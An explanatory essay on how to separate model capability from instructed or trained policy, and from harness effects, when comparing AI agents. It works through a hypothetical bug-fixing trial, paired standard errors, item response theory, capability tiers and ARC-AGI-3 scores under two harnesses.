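# Separating model capability from policy effects when comparing AI agents of different strength

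## What is being compared when two AI agents are compared

An AI agent is a language model run by software that gives it instructions, lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and calls it in a loop until it finishes a job or uses up its budget. Developers, public institutes and buyers compare agents by giving them the same tasks and counting the successes. The count depends on capability, which is what the model can achieve on a class of tasks under stated conditions. It also depends on policy, which is the instructed or trained rule the agent uses to decide when to act, ask, check, abstain or stop. When two agents differ in both capability and policy, one score per agent cannot separate the two effects.

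In a hypothetical case, a software company tries two agents on the same 100 bugs. The first uses a strong model and is instructed to submit a fix only when it is confident, and otherwise to return the bug to an engineer. The second uses a weaker model and is instructed to submit its best attempt every time. In the company's tests, the first agent fixes 52 bugs and the second fixes 60. This result doesn't establish that the weaker model is better at fixing bugs, because the agents also had different instructions about when to submit a fix.

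The two scores do not separate capability from policy, because the strong model handed back 45 bugs and nobody knows how many of those it would have fixed had it tried. Comparing only the fixes each agent submitted does not solve the problem either. The cautious agent was right in 52 of 55 (about 95%) and the bold one in 60 of 100, but the cautious agent chose its 55 bugs and presumably chose the easier ones.

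### Model, harness and agent

The model is the trained network, with its weights fixed. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, budget and stopping rules; many authors call it a scaffold. An agent is a model running in a harness. The AI developer Anthropic uses the word in the same way: in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, to evaluate an agent is to evaluate harness and model working together. (Anthropic also speaks of an "evaluation harness", the machinery that runs the tests and collects the grades. That is a different thing, and "harness" below never means it.)

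A task is a single test with defined inputs and a success criterion, and each attempt at it is a run. The verifier, which Anthropic calls a grader, checks the result. It can be a set of software tests, a human expert, or another model with a marking scheme. A good verifier does not rely on the agent's own account of its work. For example, if an agent says it has booked a flight, the verifier checks whether the airline's database contains the reservation.

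Models produce their output partly by chance, so the same agent can pass a task today and fail it tomorrow. Each task therefore has its own success probability, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another. Write $p_i(M, H)$ for the probability that model $M$ in harness $H$ passes the verifier on task $i$. The agent's success rate on a set of $n$ tasks is the average of these probabilities,

$$P(M, H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(M, H),$$

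and the score from an actual test is an estimate of that average.

The notation has two arguments because $p_i(M)$ is undefined without a harness. A model alone cannot even open a file. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write a benchmark score as $B(M, H)$ for the same reason and describe what the harness does. It assembles the text the model sees, parses the model's output as an answer or a tool call, passes tool calls on, handles errors, compresses the record of earlier steps when it grows too long, and ends the run.

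Small choices at any of these points can turn a pass into a fail. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes a tool call with one stray comma. A strict harness records a failed call, while a lenient one repairs the comma and continues. Memory handling can also change the result. If a harness drops the oldest steps once the record is full, the model may lose an early observation and fail a long task that it would have solved in a harness that could retrieve the observation.

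In $p_i(M, H)$, policy can be part of both $H$ and $M$. The sentence telling the strong agent to hand back doubtful bugs is part of its harness, and the company can delete it. But a developer can also train caution into a model, and that caution remains part of $M$ in every harness. Separating the model from the harness therefore doesn't separate capability from policy, and swapping harnesses reveals only the part of a policy that is in the harness.

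### Three questions behind one score

Suppose the company now exchanges the two instructions, changes nothing else, and runs the two combinations it had left out.

| Agent | Bugs fixed | Wrong fixes submitted | Bugs handed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, bold | 72 | 28 | 0 |
| Strong model, cautious | 52 | 3 | 45 |
| Weak model, bold | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Weak model, cautious | 40 | 6 | 54 |

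To find out which model is stronger, the company compares them under the same instruction. The strong model leads by 72 to 60 when both are told to be bold and by 52 to 40 when both are told to be cautious.

*Which policy is better?* Answering this means comparing the two policies within the same model. Each model makes 20 fewer correct fixes under the cautious policy, so the bold policy is better by that count. But caution also reduces the strong model's wrong fixes from 28 to 3, so it is better when those are counted instead. A policy is better only by some stated measure, and a verifier that records only successes will favour boldness almost by construction, because an agent that abstains can never pass.

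With both answers in hand, the puzzling gap comes apart. Let $S$ and $W$ be the strong and weak models, and $H_c$ and $H_b$ the cautious and bold harnesses. In percentage points,

$$P(S, H_c) - P(W, H_b) = \underbrace{[P(S, H_b) - P(W, H_b)]}_{+12} + \underbrace{[P(S, H_c) - P(S, H_b)]}_{-20} = -8.$$

The weaker model came out ahead because its instruction was worth more than its weakness cost. (The sum comes out this cleanly because the invented numbers make caution equally expensive for both models. Real models need not oblige.)

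Which complete agent the company should deploy depends on how much harm a wrong fix does. Count a correct fix as 1, a bug handed back as 0 and a wrong fix as a loss of $c$. The strong, cautious agent is then worth $52 - 3c$ and the weak, bold one $60 - 40c$, so the cautious agent is the better choice when $c$ exceeds 8/37, or a little over a fifth. If the company can rewrite the instructions, it can also run the strong model boldly. That agent is worth $72 - 28c$, which is more than the weak, bold one at every value of $c$. Leaving price aside, the weak, bold agent that won the original test is then never the right choice. The company should run the strong model boldly if $c$ is below 0.8 and cautiously if it is above 0.8.

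Zhang and colleagues describe a related confusion about published scores. Readers treat the same score as a property of the model when they compare results across papers, of the benchmark when they track the field's progress, and of the agent when they decide what to deploy. Zhang and colleagues consider only the last reading well defined. That seems right, though the bug-fixing case suggests a qualification. The figures 52 and 60 are well-defined properties of two agents, but they don't determine which one to deploy until someone decides how heavily to weigh errors.

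### What belongs to the candidate and what belongs to the conditions

The same pair of scores can be sound evidence for one of these questions and worthless for another. Zhu and colleagues, whose paper also circulates under the title *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, offer a way to keep track. An evaluator should first declare the *candidate boundary*, which marks off the thing under comparison from everything around it. Whatever lies outside the boundary is a condition, and the evaluator has to state which conditions are fixed, which are matched and which vary on purpose. (They call this statement a "condition policy". It has nothing to do with an agent's policy, so "conditions" will do here.)

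Two agents can work under matched conditions without having identical runs. If they browse the same website under the same access rules, they will click on different links and see different pages. Their conditions still match because these differences come from the agents' own actions.

If the candidate is a model, the whole harness is outside the candidate and should be the same for every model. If the candidate is a complete agent, its prompts, tools and memory are part of it, and its builders may tune them as they like, but the tasks, verifier, access rules and resource budget stay the same for all agents. Zhu and colleagues use a change of prompt to show why this boundary matters. Changing the prompt can test the robustness of a fixed model, but not of a fixed agent that includes its prompt, because the change creates a new agent.

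The scheme does not include a policy as a separate candidate, but it extends easily to that case. The candidate is then the instruction to be cautious or bold, and the model falls outside the boundary and becomes a condition that the evaluator either fixes or deliberately varies.

Their test for a flawed comparison follows from this. Any systematic difference between runs confounds the result unless it belongs to the declared candidate or is a condition that the evaluator varies deliberately. The company's original trial fails this test if the question is which model is stronger, because the instructions differed between runs, are not part of the candidate, and nobody matched them. The trial is fine for finding out which of two finished products fixes more bugs, since the instructions are then part of the products.

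*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) draws a fixed line between the evaluated subject, identified by such things as its version and architecture, and its "operational context", which includes settings, auxiliary tools and token budgets. This division suits a comparison of models, but it treats as context much of what a buyer of finished agents is purchasing.

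Even when the model is the candidate, researchers disagree about whether to hold the harness constant. Zhu and colleagues liken a shared harness to a wind tunnel, which keeps air density, temperature and flow speed constant so that only the wing differs between runs. They concede that no reference harness is neutral, and they warn in particular against using a commercial product as one. If its makers built it around one model, testing another model in it may measure how well that model fits the harness.

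Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do have a reason to tune the harness to each model instead, because results from a poorly suited prompt reveal little about what the model could do with a better one. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends the same grading for every model but lets evaluators hold prompts and settings constant or tune them, depending on what they want to learn. The document covers tests of models and leaves agents largely to other documents, but this rule applies to agents too.

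To decide which model is stronger, an evaluator can compare $P(M_1, H^*)$ with $P(M_2, H^*)$ in one shared harness $H^*$, or compare the models with each in the harness that suits it best. The two methods may give different answers, and the second is fair only if the evaluator puts similar effort into tuning the harness for each model.

Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. A *locked-harness* protocol runs every model in one specified harness, so its ranking holds only for that harness. A *factorial* protocol varies models and harnesses together in a grid, of which the four-row table above is the smallest example. They favour disclosure so strongly because they believe that, on long tasks and among models of similar strength, the harness often moves scores more than the model does. The argument about boundaries does not depend on that belief, because a harness that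 moves a score by only two points still confounds the comparison.

### A few statistical terms

A *contrast* is the difference between the average results of two conditions, such as 60% minus 52% in the original trial. Contrasts between success rates are measured in *percentage points*. A fall from 60% to 52% is 8 percentage points, although it is about 13% of the starting value.

*Confounding* occurs when something other than the factor of interest differs systematically between the two sides of a comparison and also affects the result. In the company's trial, the instruction confounds the comparison between models. More data would not fix this. With a million bugs, the company would know the 8-point gap very precisely but still not know how much of it came from the models and how much from the instruction.

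If the company had skipped the trial and used last year's records, in which its engineers sent the worst bugs to the strong model and told it to be careful, bug difficulty would have confounded comparisons of both models and instructions. The classic remedy is *random assignment*. If a coin toss decides which instruction each bug gets, hard bugs are split about equally between the instructions, and so is every other relevant trait, including those nobody thought to record. An evaluator can randomly assign instructions but not strength, because a strong model comes with its own training data and habits. A comparison of two models therefore includes the effects of all these differences.

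On a test bench, the company can go further and give every bug to every agent. The benefit of these *paired runs* is a smaller *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the value that endless repetition would give. For a single score, the standard error is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by $\sqrt{n}$, or about 4.9 points for 60 successes in 100. For the gap between 60% and 52% on two separate sets of 100 bugs, it is about 7.0 points. As a rule of thumb, a gap smaller than two standard errors could easily be luck, and this 8-point gap is well below that 14-point threshold.

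Pairing helps because much of that uncertainty comes from the bugs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, writes each result as a general average, plus an effect of the model, plus an effect of the question, plus noise. If two agents face the same question and the evaluator subtracts one result from the other, the effect of the question cancels. Let $d_i$ be the difference on task $i$ and $\bar d$ the average difference. The paired standard error is

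$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2}.$$

Suppose both agents fixed 45 of the bugs, only the strong, cautious agent fixed another 7, only the weak, bold agent fixed another 15, and neither fixed the remaining 33. Calculating the standard error of the gap from the per-bug differences lowers it from 7.0 to about 4.6 points, with no extra runs. This reduction depends on the two agents tending to find the same tasks hard. The 8-point gap could still be luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using question-level differences whenever two models take the same test.

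These formulas treat the 100 bugs as a sample from a larger population. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Dividing the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the uncertainty for the wider population. If the company cares only about these 100 bugs, the formula overstates the uncertainty, because the only uncertainty left is random variation between runs.

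Success rates are limited to between 0% and 100%, so the same improvement can look smaller in percentage points near those limits than near 50%. *Log-odds* have no such limits. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50%, about 2.9 at 95% and about −2.9 at 5%. An improvement of 0.4 in log-odds raises a 50% success rate to about 60%, but raises a 95% success rate only to about 96.6%.

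Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use this scale to give $p_i(M, H)$ a definite form. In the notation used here, their model is

$$\ln\frac{p_i(M,H)}{1-p_i(M,H)} = \theta_M + \theta_H - \beta_i,$$

where $\theta_M$ is the ability of the model, $\theta_H$ the contribution of the harness and $\beta_i$ the difficulty of the task. The formula is convenient because it allows a prediction for a pairing of model and harness that nobody has run, provided that each has appeared in some other pairing. It buys this with a strong assumption, namely that a given harness adds the same amount to every model's log-odds. Zhang and colleagues give a reason to doubt it: a harness that makes the model check its own work should do more for a model that is often confidently wrong than for one that is already careful.

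## What a model can do, and how models are sorted into tiers

An evaluator who compares models in one shared harness, $H^*$, and one who compares each model in the harness that suits it best are using different definitions of capability. In the notation of the previous section, the two definitions are

$$C_{\text{common}}(M) = P(M, H^*), \qquad C_{\text{best}}(M) = \max_H P(M, H).$$

The maximum covers only harnesses that keep to the same access rules and budget. Nobody can try every such harness, so a "best" score is the best anyone has found so far.

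Which model counts as stronger can depend on the definition. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses, from a bare one to an elaborate one, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python software. In the middle harness, Kimi K2.6 fixed 59.0% of the bugs, GPT-5.4 58.5% and GLM-5.1 56.5%. If each model is judged by its best result across the harnesses, the order reverses, with GLM-5.1 at 65.5%, GPT-5.4 at 63.5% and Kimi K2.6 at 60.5%. All three did best in the elaborate harness, so the two rankings would have matched if the evaluators had used that as the common harness.

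### From a score to an ability

Both definitions yield a percentage on one set of tasks. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who reads such a percentage as capability relies on a theory of capability, usually without stating it. The usual theory is *classical test theory*, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error, every task counts equally, and capability is the average.

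*Item response theory* (IRT), which comes from educational testing, starts from a hidden ability and works out how likely a test-taker of that ability is to pass each task. The formula of Ge and colleagues in the previous section belongs to this family. A common version, the two-parameter logistic model, is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the ability of the test-taker and $b$ the difficulty of the task, both on the same scale. The remaining parameter, $a$, is the task's *discrimination*, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. For an ability of 1, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5, the probability of success is $\sigma(1.5)$, or about 82%. A weaker test-taker with an ability of 0 would pass the same task half the time. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the stronger one would pass 62% of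 the time and the weaker one still 50%, so the task would do little to tell them apart. (Jo and Wilson write the formula as $\sigma(a\theta - b)$. Their $b$ is the difficulty used here multiplied by $a$.)

Two agents that each fix 60 of 100 bugs can receive different ability estimates because tasks differ in discrimination, which is how sharply they separate stronger agents from weaker ones. The agent that fixed more of the highly discriminating bugs gets the higher estimate. Under classical test theory, both agents would get the same score.

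The formula makes several assumptions, most of which fit AI agents poorly. One is that performance on every task depends on the same ability, $\theta$. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports evidence for two distinct abilities in planning alone. If one model leads on the first and another on the second, which model is stronger depends on the ability being compared.

The formula also assumes that, once ability is known, success on one task doesn't help predict success on another. A harness that mishandles one type of file violates this assumption because all tasks with that type of file fail together.

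*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) requires $a$ to be zero or more so that success never becomes less likely as ability rises. Policy can violate this assumption. For example, a strong model may notice that a request is ambiguous and stop to ask, while a weak one guesses and is sometimes right.

Finally, each task must have the same difficulty and discrimination for every group of test-takers. A task that closely resembles one developer's training data is easier for that developer's models than for other models of the same general ability. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among the conditions researchers must check before treating an ability estimate as valid across populations. It also notes that the ability scale has no natural zero or unit. An ability of 2 is therefore not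 twice an ability of 1, and estimates from separate analyses are not comparable until something, such as shared tasks, links their scales.

The ability estimate still depends on policy. Suppose the 100 bugs in the software company's trial are all equally hard, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Ability is then the log-odds of success. The strong model's estimated ability is 0.94 under the bold instruction and 0.08 under the cautious one, and the weak model's is 0.41 under the bold instruction. An analyst who fitted the formula to the original trial would wrongly conclude that the weak model had the higher ability.

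Jo and Wilson trace this kind of error to the assumption that mistakes are random noise. That may be nearly true of human test-takers, but an AI system's results shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the context, including its instructions. Jo and Wilson propose adding a separate term for each. A term for instructions would account for the company's order to be cautious, but caution learned in training would still be part of $\theta$.

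### Sorting models into tiers

Researchers often sort models into tiers by price, size, release date or a capability index, and treat the models in each tier as similar in strength. They can then ask whether a policy works differently for strong and weak models without relying on a single model at each level.

Price is the easiest to look up. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, the developer and blogger Simon Willison noted that it would cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.) Anthropic charges the same for Claude Fable 5.1, and Willison called Astra OpenAI's competitor to Fable. At the low end of the market, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes Muse Ember, which Meta sells at $0.10 per million input tokens for repetitive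 agent tasks. A hundredfold difference in price very likely reflects some difference in strength, but smaller differences may reflect only what sellers think customers will pay.

A model's size, whether measured in parameters or training compute, has the advantage that no policy can alter it. But Ge and colleagues point out that training compute is unknown for many models, especially proprietary ones.

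Release dates are public, and newer models are usually stronger, but exceptions are not rare. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared successive generations on the same tasks. It reported that the newer models did worse on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set. AISI has not yet published the full analysis, so it is hard to tell how much of this is chance.

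A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. PYMNTS reports, for example, that Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65. An index measures strength more directly than a price or a date. But tiers based on an index also reflect policy, because every score in the index came from a model that followed some policy in some harness.

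Sorting models into tiers by their observed scores can mislead. For example, model A would fix 72 of 100 bugs if it attempted them all, but it fixes 52 because its developer has trained it to hand back doubtful ones. Model B attempts everything and fixes 60. A researcher sets the boundary between tiers at 55, which puts B in the upper tier and A in the lower, and then tells both models to submit their best attempt every time. If A obeys fully, it rises to 72, while B stays at 60. Attempting every bug then appears to add 20 points in the weak tier and nothing in the strong one. But A is the stronger model and was in the weak tier only because it was cautious, so the difference between tiers results from how the models were sorted.

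The circularity is only partial, because test scores do reflect capability, and a model that scores 5% is probably not a highly capable model held back by a cautious policy. The problem matters most near the boundaries, where a difference in policy or a lucky run is enough to move a model from one tier to the next. Luck also creates a false impression of improvement if the researcher uses the same scores to set the tiers and to measure the change. Some models will be in the lower tier because they scored low by chance, and they will tend to improve on the next test whatever instruction they get.

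Researchers can reduce the problem by sorting models into tiers using different tasks from those in the experiment, and by running the sorting test in the same harness for every model, with an instruction to attempt everything. They can also repeat the analysis with tiers based on price or release date. A result that appears only when test scores define the tiers is suspect. Giving every model the same instruction can remove differences between instructions, but not any trained-in caution that persists despite the instruction to attempt everything.

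### The case for each kind of harness

The choice between a common harness and the best harness for each model affects the tiers as well as individual comparisons. The argument for a common harness is short:

1. If two sets of runs differ in one respect only, any systematic difference in their results comes from that respect.
2. In a common harness, the runs differ only in the model.
3. So the difference in results comes from the model.

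The argument for the best harness runs as follows:

1. Capability is what a model can achieve, and a poor result in an unsuitable harness does not establish what it can achieve.
2. Developers train their models to work in particular ways, and any common harness fits some models' training better than others'.
3. So a common harness understates some models more than others.

Both conclusions can be true. How well a model fits $H^*$ is a fact about the model, so the difference does come from the model, as claimed in the first argument. But to conclude that the model with the higher score in $H^*$ would also lead in other harnesses, we must assume that changing the harness shifts all the models' scores by about the same amount. Advocates of the best harness reject this assumption, and so do Zhang and colleagues, who cite a case on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which a harness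 tuned for one model produced a lower score with another.

The second argument also has weak points. Its first premise is sound, but "the best harness" may contain a good deal of human ingenuity. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game environment in a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar environment. Most of the 97.1% apparently came from a strategy that a person had worked out for that environment, but a comparison of best harnesses would credit it to the model.

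Searching for the best harness also inflates the score. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60% in each of five harnesses, and an evaluator tests each one on a fresh set of 100 tasks. The five scores will vary by chance around 60%, with a standard error of 4.9 points each, and the highest will average about 66%. A developer that tries fifty harnesses for its own model and one for a rival's gives its own model an advantage, even if all the harnesses are equally good. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another.

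### When the budget is part of the harness

Every harness limits *test-time compute*, the computation a model may use while it works on a task, usually counted in tokens. Giving every model the same limit seems a clear example of fair conditions, so it is a good test of the argument for a common harness.

AISI tested agents on several benchmarks with a range of token budgets. Agents solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. But on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

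Newer models gained more from a larger token budget than older ones did. AISI measures the difference with a *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the horizon at the current frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend in the best horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so testing only at the smaller one would have underestimated the pace of progress.

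A cap has this effect because longer tasks need more tokens, so it cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the ones that separate strong models from weak ones. If the budget runs out after an hour's worth of work, a model that can finish jobs of up to ten hours gets the same score as one that can only finish jobs of up to an hour.

AISI found that the size of the gap between two models depends on the budget they are given, which counts against the idea that one common setting gives *the* difference between them. The second premise of the common-harness argument still holds, since the models had the same budget and nothing else varied. An evaluator can account for the effect of budget by running all the models at the same series of budgets and reporting a curve for each, which requires no tuning to individual models.

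The finding also complicates the best-harness definition. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the reported score is only a lower bound on its best score, so $C_{\text{best}}$ has a definite value only at a stated budget.

Policy affects these curves too. An agent can benefit from 50 million tokens only if it keeps working, and some models tend to stop early. Jo and Wilson suggest estimating each model's "deliberation propensity", meaning how freely it uses computation across tasks, separately from its ability. AISI's curves combine the two, so a newer model may gain more because it uses extra tokens better or because it is less likely to stop early.

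### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares a model's play, including the number of actions it takes, with a human baseline, so it reflects more than the share of games solved. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, gives headline scores for Astra in September 2026 of 62.7% in a "Standard harness" and 99.9% in a "Provider Adapter harness".

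The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every developer's models. A model can carry notes from one move to the next, but it has to select what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that each developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and applies *compaction*, which condenses a long history so the model can keep using it.

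The two headline figures come from different settings of *reasoning effort*, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% comes from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". The full results allow a comparison at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
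| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raises the score by 35.9 points at maximum effort and by 80.5 points at low effort. Reasoning effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize publishes single runs, not averages, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores could be chance, but the gap between the two harnesses is far too large for that. The Provider Adapter run was also cheaper at every setting. At maximum effort it cost about $17,000, against $26,000 in the Standard harness.

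This supports the claim that a common harness can hide much of what a model can do. The Duke test used a hand-crafted harness, but that is not a good reason to dismiss the result. Keeping the model's own reasoning and condensing a long history are general memory aids that contain no strategy for the games.

OpenAI had made the same complaint two months earlier about an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its models learn in training to rely on private reasoning from earlier steps. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in settings that raise its models' scores, but ARC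 Prize's own runs of Astra suggest the same effect.

Whether the Standard harness is unfair *between* models is harder to say. It would have to hold back OpenAI's models more than rival models, and Astra's two scores concern only Astra. A claim from another vendor suggests that the handicap may be widespread. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved all levels in a harness with a command line and file search. This is weak evidence about the Standard harness, because it is the vendor's own result and those tools go well beyond memory. If the result holds up, though, comparing models in their best harnesses can't rank two models that both score about 100%, while their scores in the Standard harness can still differ.

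Comparing scores from two different harnesses is worse than using either harness for both models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts how news outlets, including The Next Web, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. Of that 92.1-point gap, 37.2 points are the difference between Astra's own two headline scores. The other 54.9 points separate the two models in the Standard harness, so an honest headline would still have reported a very large improvement.

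ARC Prize now publishes both scores and treats them as measuring different things. One shows how models compare through the same interface, and the other shows what a model does with its developer's own memory features. This is reasonable, but sorting models into tiers requires one score per model, so whoever builds the tiers still has to choose which score to use.

### Whether the harness outweighs the model

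The ARC-AGI-3 scores concern one model, but Zhang and colleagues believe more generally that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks, at least among models of similar strength. They call this the "Binding Constraint Thesis". They reason that a model receives only the information the harness provides, retains only what the harness keeps, and can correct a mistake only if the harness reports it. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it cannot supply feedback that the harness leaves out.

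Zhang and colleagues draw part of their evidence from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, six leading models in one standard harness scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, a range of 4.9 points. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, from that harness to Anthropic's Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. They acknowledge that such harnesses come from different teams with different budgets and differ in many ways, so we cannot tell from these figures which feature matters.

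Their own experiment is better controlled because they ran each combination of model and harness twice on the same 100 tasks, with the same 50-step limit.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The minimal harness keeps the whole record of earlier steps and does not retry failed tool calls. The improved one condenses the record, simplifies the tools and retries failed calls. The full one also checks itself at every step, detects repeated loops and can return to an earlier state. Switching harnesses changed each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a harness changed the score by 2.5 to 5. Zhang and colleagues report a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 18.48 for harnesses and 2.37 for models,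 a ratio of 7.8.

Both of those variances include the interaction, which is the amount by which a harness helps some models more than others. When the three parts are calculated separately from the table, the harness alone accounts for 16.7 of the total variance of 19.0, the interaction for 1.8 and the model alone for 0.6. The interaction is much smaller than the effect of the harness but about three times the effect of the model, which is why the ranking of the models changes from column to column.

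The ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on which models and harnesses Zhang and colleagues chose to compare. They picked the three models because a coding leaderboard placed them within a point of each other, at 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, and they built the harnesses to differ. Comparing similar models across very different harnesses almost guarantees a large ratio. The ratio falls to about 4.5 without the full harness, and it would fall further if the grid included a much weaker model. Zhang and colleagues restrict their thesis to models of comparable strength. They admit that "comparable" has no firm definition yet, because the leaderboards they rely on already mix model and harness, so the circularity of tiers also affects the scope of their thesis.

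The evidence that model rankings change is weaker than the evidence that the harness affects scores. When each pair of models was compared across each pair of harnesses, the order flipped in six of nine comparisons. Two of those flips, both between GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, depend on a half-point lead in the improved harness, or one extra success in 200 runs. The two runs of each combination of model and harness never differed by more than a point, so repeating the experiment on the same tasks would probably give similar scores, but a different set of 100 tasks might well give a different order.

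Much of what Zhang and colleagues call the harness is also policy in the sense used here. Self-checking is a rule about when to check, and the recovery system is a rule about when to go back. Once validation is active, the harness rejects empty submissions, which amounts to a rule against abstaining. Moving from the improved to the full harness added 9 points for GLM-5.1, 5 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Kimi K2.6, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to checking and recovery, based on the run logs. So a good part of the comparison between harness and model effects is a comparison between policy and model effects, and the same policy helped GLM-5.1 much more than Kimi K2.6.

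Zhang and colleagues name the work of Ge and colleagues as an outside check on their thesis, which they say would be in doubt if harnesses varied systematically less in ability than models do. Across the full range of models, harnesses do vary less. On the log-odds scale of Ge and colleagues, models run from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a span of 8.7, while harnesses run from −3.0 to 1.5, a span of 4.5. But the thesis is about comparable models, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are not comparable. The fifteen strongest models span only 2.0, while the harnesses span 2.6 without one outlier at the bottom. Read this way, the figures fit the thesis.

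These figures are shaky, however, because 46 of the 72 harnesses appear only once in the data, and those that appear once with a strong model tend to receive high values. An analyst can't separate the effect of a harness from the effect of a model if the two always appear together.

Unlike the smaller experiment, Ge and colleagues' results suggest little interaction between model and harness. Their formula has no interaction term, yet it predicts results for unseen pairings of the two almost as well as a formula fitted to all the data. On SWE-bench Verified, it gave a random success a higher predicted probability than a random failure 93% of the time, compared with 95% for the latter. This is compatible with the shifting ranks in the smaller experiment. Predictions based only on task difficulty score 85% on this measure, and an interaction of a few points would barely change the score, but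 it would be enough to reorder three models that are two points apart.

A stronger test would run every model in every harness, with models from across the range and harnesses that people use. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes Corral, an evaluation that crosses models and harnesses in this way for scientific work. The answer may also change. Ge and colleagues warn that their simple addition of model and harness may stop working as developers train more models together with specialised harnesses.

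## What counts as a policy, and how to measure it apart from ability

Rules about when to check, retry and submit produced part of the harness effects in the last section, but a policy can also be written into the instructions or trained into the model. The software company's rule that an agent should hand back doubtful bugs could be implemented in any of these places. The company can write the rule into the prompt, or add code to the harness that blocks any fix that fails the project's tests and returns the bug to an engineer. A developer can also train the model on examples in which doubtful bugs are handed back. All three methods look the same in a table of results, with fewer wrong fixes and more bugs handed back.

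Only a policy trained into the model persists when both the prompt and the harness change. Harness code is more reliable than a prompt instruction because it runs regardless of what the model writes, while an instruction works only as far as the model follows it.

A definition that covers all three has to start from behaviour. Write $\pi(m \mid x)$ for the probability that an agent makes move $m$ in situation $x$, where the moves are to act, ask, check, abstain or stop. Here $\pi$ covers only the choice among these moves, whereas in reinforcement learning it covers everything an agent does, including how it writes the fix. The *instructed* policy is the one specified in the prompt. The *enacted* policy is the $\pi$ that the agent follows in its runs.

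### Instructed and enacted policy

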